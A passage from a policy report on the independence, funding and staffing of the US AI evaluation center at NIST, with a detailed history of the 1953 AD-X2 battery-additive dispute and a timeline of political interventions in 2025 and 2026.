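But Scale has a commercial interest in the government buying more tests. Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could repeat the work "across any domains that they care about". In a proposed framework for national security testing, Scale AI called outside evaluators "the backbone" and urged the government to commission evaluations before a crisis. The company has also built a legal benchmark with Singapore's government (Sehwag, 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*).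 It signed an agreement with South Korea's AI Safety Institute in October 2025 (Scale AI, 2025). NIST could not pay Scale under the CRADA, so the company's return has to come from elsewhere, and it can advertise itself to other customers as the US government's first outside evaluator.

Scale also has ties to the companies whose models it tests. It sells training data, and in June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49 percent stake and hired Scale's chief executive. No evidence has emerged that Meta or any of Scale's customers saw the DualChem questions, but such arrangements can go wrong even when nobody intends to cheat. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for its FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. The center could reduce the risk by holding the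 DualChem questions and running the tests itself, as NIST does with its face photographs.

### The dispute over RAND

People also accused outsiders other than companies of having too much influence on the institute. On December 14, 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about planned grants for AI safety research. They complained that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not been improved by expert criticism, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). They also noted that researchers disagreed about basic definitions.

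The committee also objected to the procedure. A spokesperson for its chairman, Frank Lucas, said NIST had told staff on November 2 that it intended to fund two outside groups, without any apparent competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on November 17 or when it briefed congressional staff on December 11.

The letter did not name the groups. Politico reported in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* that one was RAND, a think tank that has advised the government since the 1940s. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of *effective altruism*, had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many give priority to preventing an AI catastrophe. Critics argued that such fears lacked evidence and distracted regulators from harm AI was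 already doing. They also suspected that the movement's ties to leading AI companies served to hold back those companies' rivals.

RAND had a more concrete conflict of interest, because its senior staff had contributed extensively to the executive order that gave NIST its new AI work, and RAND then stood to receive money for doing some of it. However, the report that RAND was a recipient relied on two unnamed sources, one of whom worked at a major technology company with interests of its own. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

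The argument resumed in March 2024, when the institute was about to hire Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher with ties to effective altruism. Two unnamed sources told VentureBeat that some NIST staff had threatened to resign because they feared for the institute's objectivity, and that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had chosen Christiano. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on weapons that the executive order required, but also understood the scientists' unease about measuring risks that were still hypothetical. Raimondo appointed Christiano head of AI safety in April.

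The critics had a good case on procedure. Their case on substance has weakened since, partly because the dangers the center tests for are less hypothetical. The center also now publishes its methods, so outsiders who disagree with its views on risk can at least dispute its measurements.

### Where capture could come from

NIST depends on industry in several ways, and the safeguards are stronger for some than for others.

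NIST's worst experience of depending on outside experts was with NSA, rather than a company. NSA supplied the suspect random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST's main safeguard is to publish drafts so that other experts can find mistakes. This only partly worked, because outsiders exposed the generator's weakness but NIST took six years to warn against using it. Publication can't protect a secret test like DualChem, because outsiders never see the questions. NIST could instead have independent chemists check the questions in confidence, or publish some of them once it stops using them.

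The other safeguard for expertise is a mixed membership. The $1,000 fee keeps few organizations out, but staff time costs far more. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, spending one day a week on a task group costs $50,000, which is a trivial expense for Google but a large one for a small nonprofit. Anyone can read the comments on a typical NIST draft, but only people named in a member's agreement may take part in the consortium's work. Outsiders therefore have little evidence on whether the mix of members has ever stopped a company from getting what it wanted.

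The center needs developers' permission to test unreleased American models, and a developer that disliked a report could stop cooperating. Fear of losing access could explain why the assessments it published up to July 2026 all focused on Chinese models, but so could the reported orders to stop publishing. Agreements with several developers reduce the risk, since one withdrawal would not end the program. But nobody knows how a developer would react to a harsh public report, because the center has not published one on an unreleased American model.

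The consortium gives companies little financial leverage over NIST. If all 280 members paid the fee, NIST would collect $280,000 a year, and losing one member would reduce that by less than half of one percent. A separate CRADA could make NIST much more dependent on a company, because the law would allow a developer to pay for several of the center's evaluators. The law leaves it to the agency to identify the conflict of interest. For grants, the safeguard is open competition, which the RAND dispute tested. Congress objected before NIST had announced any award, but it knew of the plan only because NIST had told committee staff.

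People move between the center and the companies it tests. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In 2026 Collin Burns moved from Anthropic to the center as director and was reportedly pushed out after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Neither move is evidence of wrongdoing, and the center would struggle to find people who understand frontier models if it refused everyone from the industry.

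Federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect a company they are negotiating a job with. It also permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on specific matters they handled. The rules do not cover an evaluator who softens a report because she might apply to the developer next year. No public case has tested these rules at the AI center.

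### Could NIST leave industry out?

The companies respond to worries about capture by arguing that standards written without them would not work. When the consortium was launched, Meta's Nick Clegg said industry, government and civil society had to work together to develop common standards, according to TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*. NIST had given a similar reason in 2023, saying the technology was emerging so quickly that the institute needed to be "highly interactive".

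The argument is largely right about developers. They know how their models run, what their safety filters block and how long a test can take before it delays a release. A government team working alone might write a test that no company could run, or one that measured a model in a form nobody uses. NBS needed IBM's help with DES for much the same reason.

But an institute can use a company's knowledge without letting the company make the decisions. In the AES competition, NIST chose the winner from designs the entrants supplied. The AI center could likewise ask developers whether a test is practical, while setting the questions and the pass mark itself and deciding whether to publish.

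The argument applies less well to Scale AI, which the center chose for its skill at building tests. The government employs plenty of chemists, some at national laboratories that work on weapons, and they could have written 600 questions. The company argued in 2025 that without its help governments would have to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive. That may be true, but a center that buys all its tests could lose the ability to judge them. The AI center needs its own test builders for the same reason that NIST needed more in-house cryptographers after the Dual_EC affair.

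## Money and staff

The AI center would need more people to build its own tests. Congress capped the center's spending at $10 million in fiscal 2026, less than one percent of what Congress gave NIST that year.

### Where NIST's money comes from

Congress provides most of NIST's money, one year at a time. A fiscal year starts on October 1 and is named for the year it ends in. The table separates laboratory work, which includes AI, from the programs that help manufacturers. *Earmarks* are sums that members of Congress direct to particular outside projects.

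| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories, requested | 995 | 976 | 707 | 729 |
| Laboratories, enacted | 857 | 857 | 844 | not settled |
| Manufacturing programs, requested | 375 | 212 | 37 | 37 |
| Manufacturing programs, enacted | 212 | 212 | 212 | not settled |
| Construction and repairs, enacted | 88 | 88 | 128 | not settled |
| Earmarks, enacted | 303 | 0 | 663 | not settled |

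Congress gave the laboratories less than President Biden requested but more than President Trump requested. For 2026, NIST (2025) proposed cutting laboratory research by $150 million and ending federal support for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advises small manufacturers. Congress rejected both proposals. NIST's total funding rose from $1.157 billion to $1.847 billion that year, but earmarks account for almost all of the increase, and the laboratories got $13 million less than the year before.

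NIST's 2027 budget is not yet final. The House bill would keep the manufacturing programs but give the laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the president requested, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). On September 1 Congress passed a stopgap bill to fund the government through December 11, according to *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026).

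NIST also distributes semiconductor money under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided $50 billion. It committed $30.7 billion of this in fiscal 2025, over 20 times as much as it committed for everything else. Nearly all of the $30.7 billion was for chip companies, so headlines about NIST's billions are a poor guide to its laboratories.

The rest of NIST's income comes from customers. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, other federal agencies were due to pay it about $110 million in 2026, including $39 million from the Defense Department. Fees for reference materials, calibrations and advice would bring in another $58 million. This work supports about 580 of NIST's 3,127 staff-years outside the semiconductor program. (A staff-year is one person working full time for a year.) NIST lists no income from fees or other agencies for AI.

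### Leaking roofs and unread bug reports

In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reported that more than 60 percent of NIST's research facilities fell below the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition. Roofs leaked, the power failed, and laboratories could not hold the steady temperature that precise measurement needs. Staff estimated that such problems reduced their productivity by 10 to 40 percent. Overdue repairs would cost more than $800 million, and the National Academies recommended spending $420 million to $550 million a year on buildings for at least 12 years.

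NIST has never received that much. Its 2027 request for buildings is $87.8 million, including $53.8 million for annual operating costs. At the remaining $34 million a year, clearing an $800 million backlog would take over 23 years, even if nothing else needed repair.

Other agencies can also stop funding NIST's work. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of known software flaws. Its analysts add a severity score and a list of affected products to each entry, and companies' security software relies on these details to decide what to fix first. In February 2024 NIST almost entirely stopped adding them. It blamed the growing number of flaws and "a change in interagency support".

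NIST hired a contractor that May for under $1 million and expected to catch up by the end of September, but more than 18,000 flaws were waiting for analysis by then. NIST's analysts processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, a record, but about 48,000 new ones arrived. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyze every flaw. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to be using and those in federal or critical software. It moved most of the old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". The queue is shorter mainly because NIST changed what belongs in it. A company that uses less common software may have to assess the flaws itself.

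According to NIST managers, the agency lost more than 700 positions in 2025, including 89 in the laboratory that writes its computer security standards. It fired 73 probationary employees, most of them recent hires, and many experienced people took offers to resign or retire early. The head of its Computer Security Division left, along with about a dozen colleagues.

NIST's budget shows a smaller drop, from 3,524 positions in 2025 to 3,309 in 2026, plus a cut from 472 to 335 in the semiconductor program, for a total of 352. The other losses are probably positions that NIST kept in its budget but left vacant. The president's 2027 request would keep nearly all the remaining laboratory positions but cut the money that supports their work. The program that covers disaster investigations would lose 19 percent of its funding, although two investigations are unfinished. AI is the only program that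 would get an increase.

### How much the AI center has

Published figures for the center's budget range from $10 million to $28 million, but most of the differences have simple explanations.

Congress set the lowest figure in its instructions for fiscal 2026, which gave NIST at least $55 million for AI and allowed "up to $10,000,000" of NIST's money for the center, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. FedScoop reported that Congress set the same limit in 2024, when NIST's overall budget fell by nearly 12 percent. NIST gives the center's current base as $11 million and doesn't explain the extra million, which may come from the rest of its AI money.

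Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, counts about $15 million in funding for the center. It adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology upgrades at federal agencies, because it assumes the center will spend the loan over two years. The General Services Administration, which manages the fund, announced the award in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). The money was to pay for evaluation tools and for guidance that other agencies could use.

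The loan reached NIST earlier than Transformer's estimate of $5 million for 2026 might suggest. A White House budget document in OpenOMB's *Scientific and Technical Research and Services* raises the amount available from $5.7 million to the full $10 million, apparently in fiscal 2025. But agencies often spend money after the year they receive it. NIST committed only $38 million of its $51 million for AI in 2025 and planned to commit $70 million in 2026, well above that year's $56 million. Transformer's estimate is therefore plausible, though NIST's figures do not confirm it.

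The higher figures are requests for 2027. NIST asks for $27 million in its submission, while Gates and Szakal list $28 million in their slides. The difference is probably a $0.9 million inflation adjustment included only in the slides.

The center's regular budget is therefore $10 million or $11 million, plus perhaps $5 million in temporary money. This explains why ABC News puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer puts it at about one-sixth.

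### Hiring

NIST lists 93 positions for all its AI work in 2026 and doesn't say how many belong to the center, but its plans for 2027 imply an upper limit. NIST expects 25 staff-years of new work at the center to cost $5.1 million in pay and benefits, or about $203,000 each. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 49 people if the center spent nothing on computers, contractors or travel, so the regular budget must support fewer.

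NIST wants to add 34 positions, including AI scientists, engineers and two specialists in offensive hacking. Nearly all would pay $143,913 or $169,279 a year. Most federal salaries cannot go much above $197,000, while frontier developers have advertised research jobs at over $300,000 before stock. A researcher who joins the center may be giving up more than half their income.

Federal hiring rules make it harder for NIST to add staff. President Trump froze federal hiring in January 2025 and later told agencies to hire no more than one person for every four who left, with some exceptions. Since October 2025, a committee at each agency, including its deputy head and chief of staff, has had to approve most new hires. In its own plan, NIST assumes that new positions will be vacant for an average of a quarter of the first year.

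NIST is responsible for part of the problem. In 2023 GAO told it to track how often it used hiring incentives and to plan for the departure of senior staff, and NIST still listed both tasks as unfinished in its 2027 submission. Congress could also let the center hire more people on special terms. The House bill to put the center into law caps the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire, and the bill's sponsor offered but withdrew an amendment to remove the cap, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

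### What one evaluation costs

NIST has told Congress that the center would publish four evaluation reports in 2027 with its present budget and eight with an extra $16 million. That is $4 million per additional report, but a single evaluation should cost far less because the extra staff would also write guidance and run tests that the center never publishes.

A rough estimate can start from the cost of each part. Suppose eight people at the center spend three months comparing a new open-weight model with five others. They give each model 1,000 tasks and three attempts at each task, for a total of 18,000 runs. They also rent two servers with eight AI chips each and run an uplift study with 120 people in each group. In 2025, a team led by Princeton researchers reported spending about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs for its Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or about $1.84 a run.

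| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2 staff-years at $203,000 | $407,000 |
| Agent runs | 18,000 at $1.84 | $33,000 |
| Servers for the open model | 16 chips for six weeks at $3 an hour each | $48,000 |
| Uplift study | 240 people for 8 hours at $40 an hour | $77,000 |
| Total | | $565,000 |

The staff time, chip rental and participants' wages are assumptions, and the total leaves out office space, expert graders and secure facilities for classified work. On these figures, $10 million would pay for about 17 such evaluations a year if the center did nothing else. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so many of them were probably smaller.

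Staff account for over 70 percent of the total and computing for about 14 percent. That balance depends heavily on the length of the tasks, because an agent that works for hours on a simulated break-in uses far more tokens than one that answers a short question. If the average run cost $50, the same 18,000 runs would cost $900,000, more than everything else combined. The center could cut the number of attempts, but its scores would be less certain. Or a developer could let the center use its model for free, as developers have done for the nonprofit tester METR.

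### Is it better to be small?

The center has some reasons to stay small. Transformer reports that many people consider the center's technical staff among the strongest in Washington, and a center with few positions can be selective in hiring. NIST reports no fee income for AI, so the center isn't selling its tests to the companies it measures. NIST's face recognition tests show that a modest program can have a large influence if vendors submit their products.

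Those tests are cheap partly because vendors send NIST finished programs. The AI center, by contrast, has to design new tasks every few months, and some of those tasks need chemists, biologists and hackers. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute in their documents on recent models, but none found by the American center. This is imperfect evidence, because developers choose what to put in those documents. But the British institute has more than three times the staff, and finding flaws takes staff time.

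A small budget also doesn't guarantee independence. The White House removed the center's director in April 2026, and the center relies on companies for some of what it cannot afford, such as the chemistry test. Even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, ABC News reported. OpenAI may have its own reasons, such as preferring one federal tester to many state ones, but the center would still be more independent with money from Congress than with free help from OpenAI.

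More money would not let the center outbid frontier developers for their best researchers, because the pay limits would remain. It could help more with hiring experts whom the developers compete for less. Two chemists who each wrote and checked three questions every two working days would finish a test as long as DualChem in about 200 working days. At NIST's average cost for new staff, the work would cost roughly $400,000, and the center would own the questions.

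## The AD-X2 affair of 1953

In March 1953, the Secretary of Commerce forced out the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, over its finding that AD-X2, a powder sold to revive old car batteries, did nothing useful. The finding came from one of the Bureau's smallest programs, which tested products for the Post Office and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Post Office could stop a fraudulent company's mail, and the FTC could act against false advertising. The Bureau spent about $25,000 a year on this testing, a twentieth of one percent of its budget, according to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*.

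### A packet of salts

A car battery of the time had lead plates in dilute sulfuric acid. As it discharged, fine crystals of lead sulfate formed on the plates, and charging turned them back into active material. If the battery stood unused for months, the crystals grew large and hard, and the battery became difficult to charge. Sellers had offered chemical cures for this since about 1915. The Bureau began testing them in 1919 and never found one that helped. In 1931 it published a leaflet that dismissed battery additives in general without naming any, because its policy was to keep brand names out of its publications.

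Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California, began selling AD-X2 in the late 1940s. He claimed the powder could double or triple a battery's life, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024). His consultant, Merle Randall, was a respected chemist who had retired from the University of California. But AD-X2 was almost entirely magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate (Epsom salt and Glauber's salt). The Bureau had already tested such mixtures, so when Randall wrote to it in 1948, it saw no reason to test another.

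Ritchie objected that the government was condemning a product it had never tried. The complaint was reasonable, and the Bureau handled it badly. Its battery chief, George Vinal, tested AD-X2 in early 1949 but had still not admitted it that June. In August 1950 the Bureau broke its own policy by letting the National Better Business Bureau publish a statement that named AD-X2 and said such mixtures were "not beneficial". The group, which was funded by businesses and had already complained to the FTC about Ritchie, distributed 50,000 copies.

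Some magazines took Ritchie's side, and at first his sales rose sharply. In January 1951 the Bureau published its detailed results in Circular 504, and his quarterly sales fell from $75,000 to $40,000 within the year. Ritchie asked his distributors to write to their senators. Between July and December, 28 senators and one congressman wrote to the Bureau about battery additives. Meanwhile, the Post Office and the FTC were asking the Bureau for more tests to use against him.

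### The test of June 1952

Astin, who had taken over as acting director the previous autumn, hoped to end the argument with a test Ritchie had designed himself. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) describes the test in detail.

The staff bought 25 heavy-duty bus batteries that had been in storage for about four years. Ritchie looked at the plates and approved 16 of the batteries, which the staff rewired to make 32 six-volt batteries, two to a tray. Astin and one helper from outside the battery laboratory then used a table of random numbers to decide which would get the powder. They treated both batteries in five trays, neither in another five, and one in each of the other six. That made 16 treated batteries and 16 controls. Only Astin knew which were which, so the people taking the readings could not favor either group, even unconsciously.

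The staff charged all the batteries for about four days, then discharged 22 of them and measured their energy output. They took the other ten apart so that nine judges, including Ritchie, could compare the plates.

| Measurement (average per battery) | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the acid's specific gravity during charging, ten trays | 0.198 | 0.214 |
| Total energy delivered, watt-hours | 208.3 | 205.9 |
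| Energy delivered at 300 amperes, watt-hours | 126.0 | 132.5 |

The judges could not tell treated plates from untreated ones. The electrical results did not help Ritchie either. The acid in the untreated batteries had a higher specific gravity, which is its density compared with water. Specific gravity rises as a battery charges, so the untreated batteries seem to have charged slightly better. The Bureau's statisticians checked whether this could be luck. There are 252 ways to choose five trays out of ten, and if the powder had no effect, each was equally likely. Only seven would have put the untreated group at least this far ahead, a probability of 2.8 percent. At 300 amperes, roughly what a car needs to start, the untreated batteries delivered 5 percent more energy.

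The treated batteries delivered about 1 percent more energy in total, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The best comparison is within the trays that held one battery of each kind, where the treated batteries delivered 0.84 watt-hours less than the untreated ones, with a standard error of 1.5. The test makes a gain of more than about 2 percent unlikely, but it can't rule out a smaller one.

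Ritchie rejected the result because the staff had not followed his procedure, which was to dilute the acid whenever its specific gravity passed 1.280. But the powder itself makes acid slightly denser, so the staff would have diluted the treated batteries more often and spoiled the comparison. Astin believed the two sides had agreed on a limit of 1.325, with the same treatment for every battery on a charging line, but nobody had put this in writing. Ritchie called the change a "ruinous deviation" and listed nine others. The Bureau replied that his observer had been there throughout and that Ritchie had never asked it to stop, but a signed protocol would have been a better answer.

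### What MIT found

The staff of the Senate's Select Committee on Small Business then persuaded the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to run its own tests. On December 18, 1952, the committee issued a press release about the tests, with comments by Keith Laidler, a chemist who had been working for Ritchie. Laidler wrote that they gave "complete support to the claims of the manufacturer". Newspapers reported that two of the country's best laboratories disagreed about AD-X2.

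MIT had claimed much less. Its team had found differences between treated and untreated batteries but had not said whether those differences were useful. One member, James Beattie, had written that he could not connect the effect with any benefit in normal use, but the committee left his comment out of the release.

The MIT team had used very weak acid, like that in a nearly flat battery. When the Bureau repeated the work, it could confirm only one of eight findings, that treated batteries gave off smaller bubbles while charging. The Bureau also filled old battery cells with weak acid, charged them briefly and measured the output. Cells with AD-X2 averaged 5.67 ampere-hours, cells with ordinary salts 5.45, and cells with nothing added 5.32. These differences were too small to mean anything. With distilled water instead of acid, the ordinary salts did better than AD-X2. In June 1953 Harold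 Weber, who had led the MIT work, told the Senate that it supported no conclusion about whether AD-X2 was commercially useful.

Ritchie's satisfied customers were probably telling the truth about their batteries. The packet's instructions began with cleaning the top of the battery and the terminals, and users also topped up the fluid and charged the battery slowly. These steps can revive a weak battery with or without the powder.

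### Weeks's case

The Post Office held a fraud hearing in October 1952, which Ritchie did not attend, and stopped his mail on February 24, 1953. By then Dwight Eisenhower was president and had made Sinclair Weeks, a banker and manufacturer, Secretary of Commerce. Weeks was a director of a company that had spent $1,300 to replace a worn-out battery before Ritchie's people got the old one working again. Weeks and Edward Thye, the new chairman of the Small Business Committee, appealed to the Postmaster General, who suspended the fraud order after three days.

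In his strongest argument, Weeks told the Senate that the Bureau had no authority to punish anyone, but its findings could stop a company's advertising and get its owner labeled a fraud. A small firm, he said, could not afford the experts to fight back. NIST's historian later judged this description largely accurate, and the evidence supports it. The Bureau treated its reports as the property of the agencies that ordered them, so it refused to give Ritchie the details of tests that those agencies were using against him. Vinal had also asked the National Better Business Bureau whether he should publish a new leaflet, which made the Bureau look like that group's partner.

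Weeks also complained that the Bureau's scientists "discount entirely the play of the market place". Thye made the same point in the hearings, saying that businessmen who kept reordering the powder "can't be all fools". Astin answered that a fleet owner would learn something only by treating half the vehicles and comparing them with the rest. He was right, because repeat orders don't show that the powder is the reason customers are happy. But the historian Joseph Martin (2025) thinks the senators' question was fair. Astin could not say for certain why so many experienced people liked AD-X2, and his statistical methods were new and hard to explain to laymen.

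Even if Weeks was right about the Bureau's power, firing its director would not have given small firms a way to appeal. Astin had already suggested something closer to a remedy when he urged Weeks in writing to have outside scientists review both the Bureau and its battery work, but Weeks had not replied.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

On March 24 an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation. Astin resigned because he believed the Bureau could not function without the Secretary's support. Drew Pearson broke the news on March 31 in a column that ran in some 300 newspapers, according to Schooley's *Allen V. Astin*. Weeks made his remark about the marketplace to the Senate the same day.

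On April 3, employees arriving for work found two dozen carnations at the gates with a card reading "in memory of Dr. A.V. Astin", according to History Today's *AD-X2*. Martin (2025) reports in *Science under Fire* that more than 12 organizations publicly condemned the dismissal. In American Quarterly's *Acid Test*, a note on his research, Martin suggests that Weeks may have expected little fuss because measurement is dull work, but that other scientists depended on it and held it in high esteem.

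About 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to quit. Defense research made up 85 percent of the Bureau's work, and the head of its weapons divisions warned that losing people would set back the country's guided missile program.

Weeks also wanted the National Academy of Sciences to judge the battery tests, but its president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed on for the time being. Weeks agreed on April 17, one day before the resignation was to take effect. Bronk also sat on the Bureau's outside visiting committee, whose members had not been sure that Astin was the right director. Martin found that they had considered using the crisis to replace Astin with someone they preferred, but backed him once they saw what was at stake.

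On May 1 the American Physical Society declared that scientists must not distort their conclusions under political pressure. The Senate hearings ran from June 22 to 26. Ritchie testified for more than five hours and Astin for about eight, but the committee still considered the question of AD-X2 open. On August 20 the Postmaster General canceled the fraud order, saying there was not enough proof that Ritchie meant to deceive. Weeks announced the next day that Astin would keep his job.

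The Academy's committee, led by the retired General Electric executive Zay Jeffries, finished its report on October 30. *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (Physics Today, 1953) reported that the committee called the Bureau's tests "excellent" and found enough evidence that AD-X2 was "without merit". According to APS News, Weeks never officially admitted that the Bureau had been right about the powder.

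### What the Bureau lost

Ritchie went on selling AD-X2. The FTC charged him with false advertising in 1954 and held 103 hearing sessions. Its examiner decided that the users' testimony balanced the scientific evidence, and in May 1956 the commission dismissed the case. Ritchie then advertised that the government had tested and approved his product, and the FTC ordered him to stop in 1960. He sued the government for $2.4 million but asked for the suit to be dismissed after seeing the government's evidence.

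The Bureau became less free to warn the public. In the spring of 1953 Sheaffer had ordered it to stop distributing Circular 504 and its other reports on additives, and the staff stored them in an attic. As far as NIST's historian could determine, nobody ever lifted the ban. A second review committee, under Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, recommended that the Secretary share responsibility for policy on testing commercial products. The Bureau eventually gave up such testing, which kept it out of similar disputes but left regulators without a neutral laboratory for such tests.

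Kelly's committee also thought that weapons work had grown too large, and in September 1953 the Bureau transferred 2,000 people to the Army and Navy. The transfer might have happened without AD-X2, and it also had some benefit. NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957* says the Bureau had plenty of military money while its basic appropriation was "declining disastrously". The committee urged the government to spend more on the Bureau's basic work. Astin remained director until 1969, and Weeks strongly supported him.

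Martin calls the outcome a political and institutional victory rather than a factual one. The scientists defended their control of the laboratory but did not persuade the government to act on its findings.

### What protected the Bureau

Four things helped to save Astin and the Bureau:

- The tests were repeatable. The Bureau got the same answer from different batteries and with Ritchie's own procedure, and it could show why MIT's results looked different. This did not prevent the firing, but it meant that a review could only help the Bureau.
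- Scientists outside the government organized within days, and Bronk had something that Weeks wanted.
- Weeks and Astin both accepted the National Academy as a judge. Ritchie never accepted a result that went against him, but by then the decision about Astin no longer depended on his consent.
- Newspapers made the dismissal a national story. Many had sympathized with Ritchie as a small businessman fighting the government, and they changed sides when the government fired a civil servant over a test result.

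Astin's personality helped as well. He was reserved and kept his politics to himself, and at the end of his testimony even Thye said he would like Astin as a friend. Astin's predecessor, Edward Condon, was an outspoken liberal who had resigned in 1951 under attack from the House Committee on Un-American Activities.

Astin served at the President's pleasure, without civil service protection, and Weeks was entitled to ask for his resignation. The White House could likewise remove the AI center's director in 2026. Weeks could have let Astin's resignation take effect on April 18 if he had been willing to do without the Academy's review.

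## Political direction of the AI center in 2025 and 2026

Weeks told the Senate why he objected to the Bureau's work. The Trump administration has intervened in the AI center more often, but in 2026 it rarely gave its reasons, and several reports of these interventions rely on unnamed sources.

| Date | What happened | Who ordered it | Legal basis | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | New wording in the consortium's agreement | NIST, to match the administration's priorities | NIST sets the terms of its own agreements | Documented |
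| June 3, 2025 | New name and mission | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | The Secretary's powers over NIST | Documented |
| July 23, 2025 | Instruction to cut topics from the AI Risk Management Framework | White House | A policy plan, which Commerce carries out | Documented |
| April 2026 | Removal of Collin Burns | Commerce, reportedly at the White House's insistence | The Secretary appoints NIST's staff | Commerce confirmed the change but not the reported motive |
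| May 2026 | Deletion of an announcement | Unknown | Commerce runs its own website | Reuters checked the site |
| June 2026 | Halt to public model assessments | Reportedly the National Cyber Director and other officials | Unclear | Unnamed sources |
| July 2026 | Resignation of Chris Fall | No known order | None needed | Commerce confirmed it but gave no reason |
| Autumn 2026 | Third name | President Trump, who told agencies to use the term "super intelligence" | Executive order | Documented |
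| By November 2026 | Request to report informally to the White House | An office that nobody has named | No published order | Two unnamed former officials |

### New priorities in 2025

In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members a revised agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted members to contribute, dropped work on labeling AI-generated content, and asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias." Favoring one political party is a flaw worth measuring in a model, but ideological bias is harder to define than the differences in error rates that NIST already measures in face recognition. The new wording also gave members less reason to work on those differences.

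When Lutnick renamed the institute that June, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security." A year later, the administration restricted what the center published, mainly on national security grounds.

The White House's AI Action Plan, which followed in July, recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. The White House chose these cuts without going back to the hundreds of organizations that had contributed to the framework, and this departure from NIST's process mattered more than the cuts themselves. NIST has not yet issued the revised version.

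In the same plan, the White House told the center to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate." Officials therefore wanted to address misinformation less in the general framework and more in reports on China.

By March 2026 the center had five focus areas, according to slides from NIST (2026). Two were about spreading American AI, at home and abroad. The others were tracking competition with China, helping Americans deploy AI securely, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

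### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, was the center's director for four days in April 2026. The Commerce Department described this as a change of plan. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still in the hiring process, and that an official thanked Burns for being willing to serve.

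The Washington Post gave a different account, reporting that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Commerce could reasonably have objected that Burns would be testing his former employer's products, but it did not give that reason.

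On May 5, under Fall, the center announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios reported that the center had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan. Fall said in the announcement that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential." Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. The link first gave an error message and later led to the center's home page, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026). Neither Commerce nor the White House immediately answered questions about it.

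Deleting the announcement made it harder for the public to find out what the companies had agreed to, but it did not by itself cancel the agreements. In July two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models.

Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned in July after about three months as director. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) quoted a Commerce spokesperson as saying that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would become the center's acting head. Collins noted in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (2026) that nobody had given a reason for the departure. The center had played only a marginal role in that summer's decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but there is no evidence that Fall left because of this. In November the center still had no permanent head.

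### What the publication halt covers

On June 9 The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. The order, signed a week earlier, set up voluntary early access to frontier models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the Journal's account, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

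Cairncross's authority to give such an order is doubtful. By law he advises the President and coordinates cybersecurity policy, while NIST's director reports to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary or the President could have given the order, but no written version that would show whether either did has become public.

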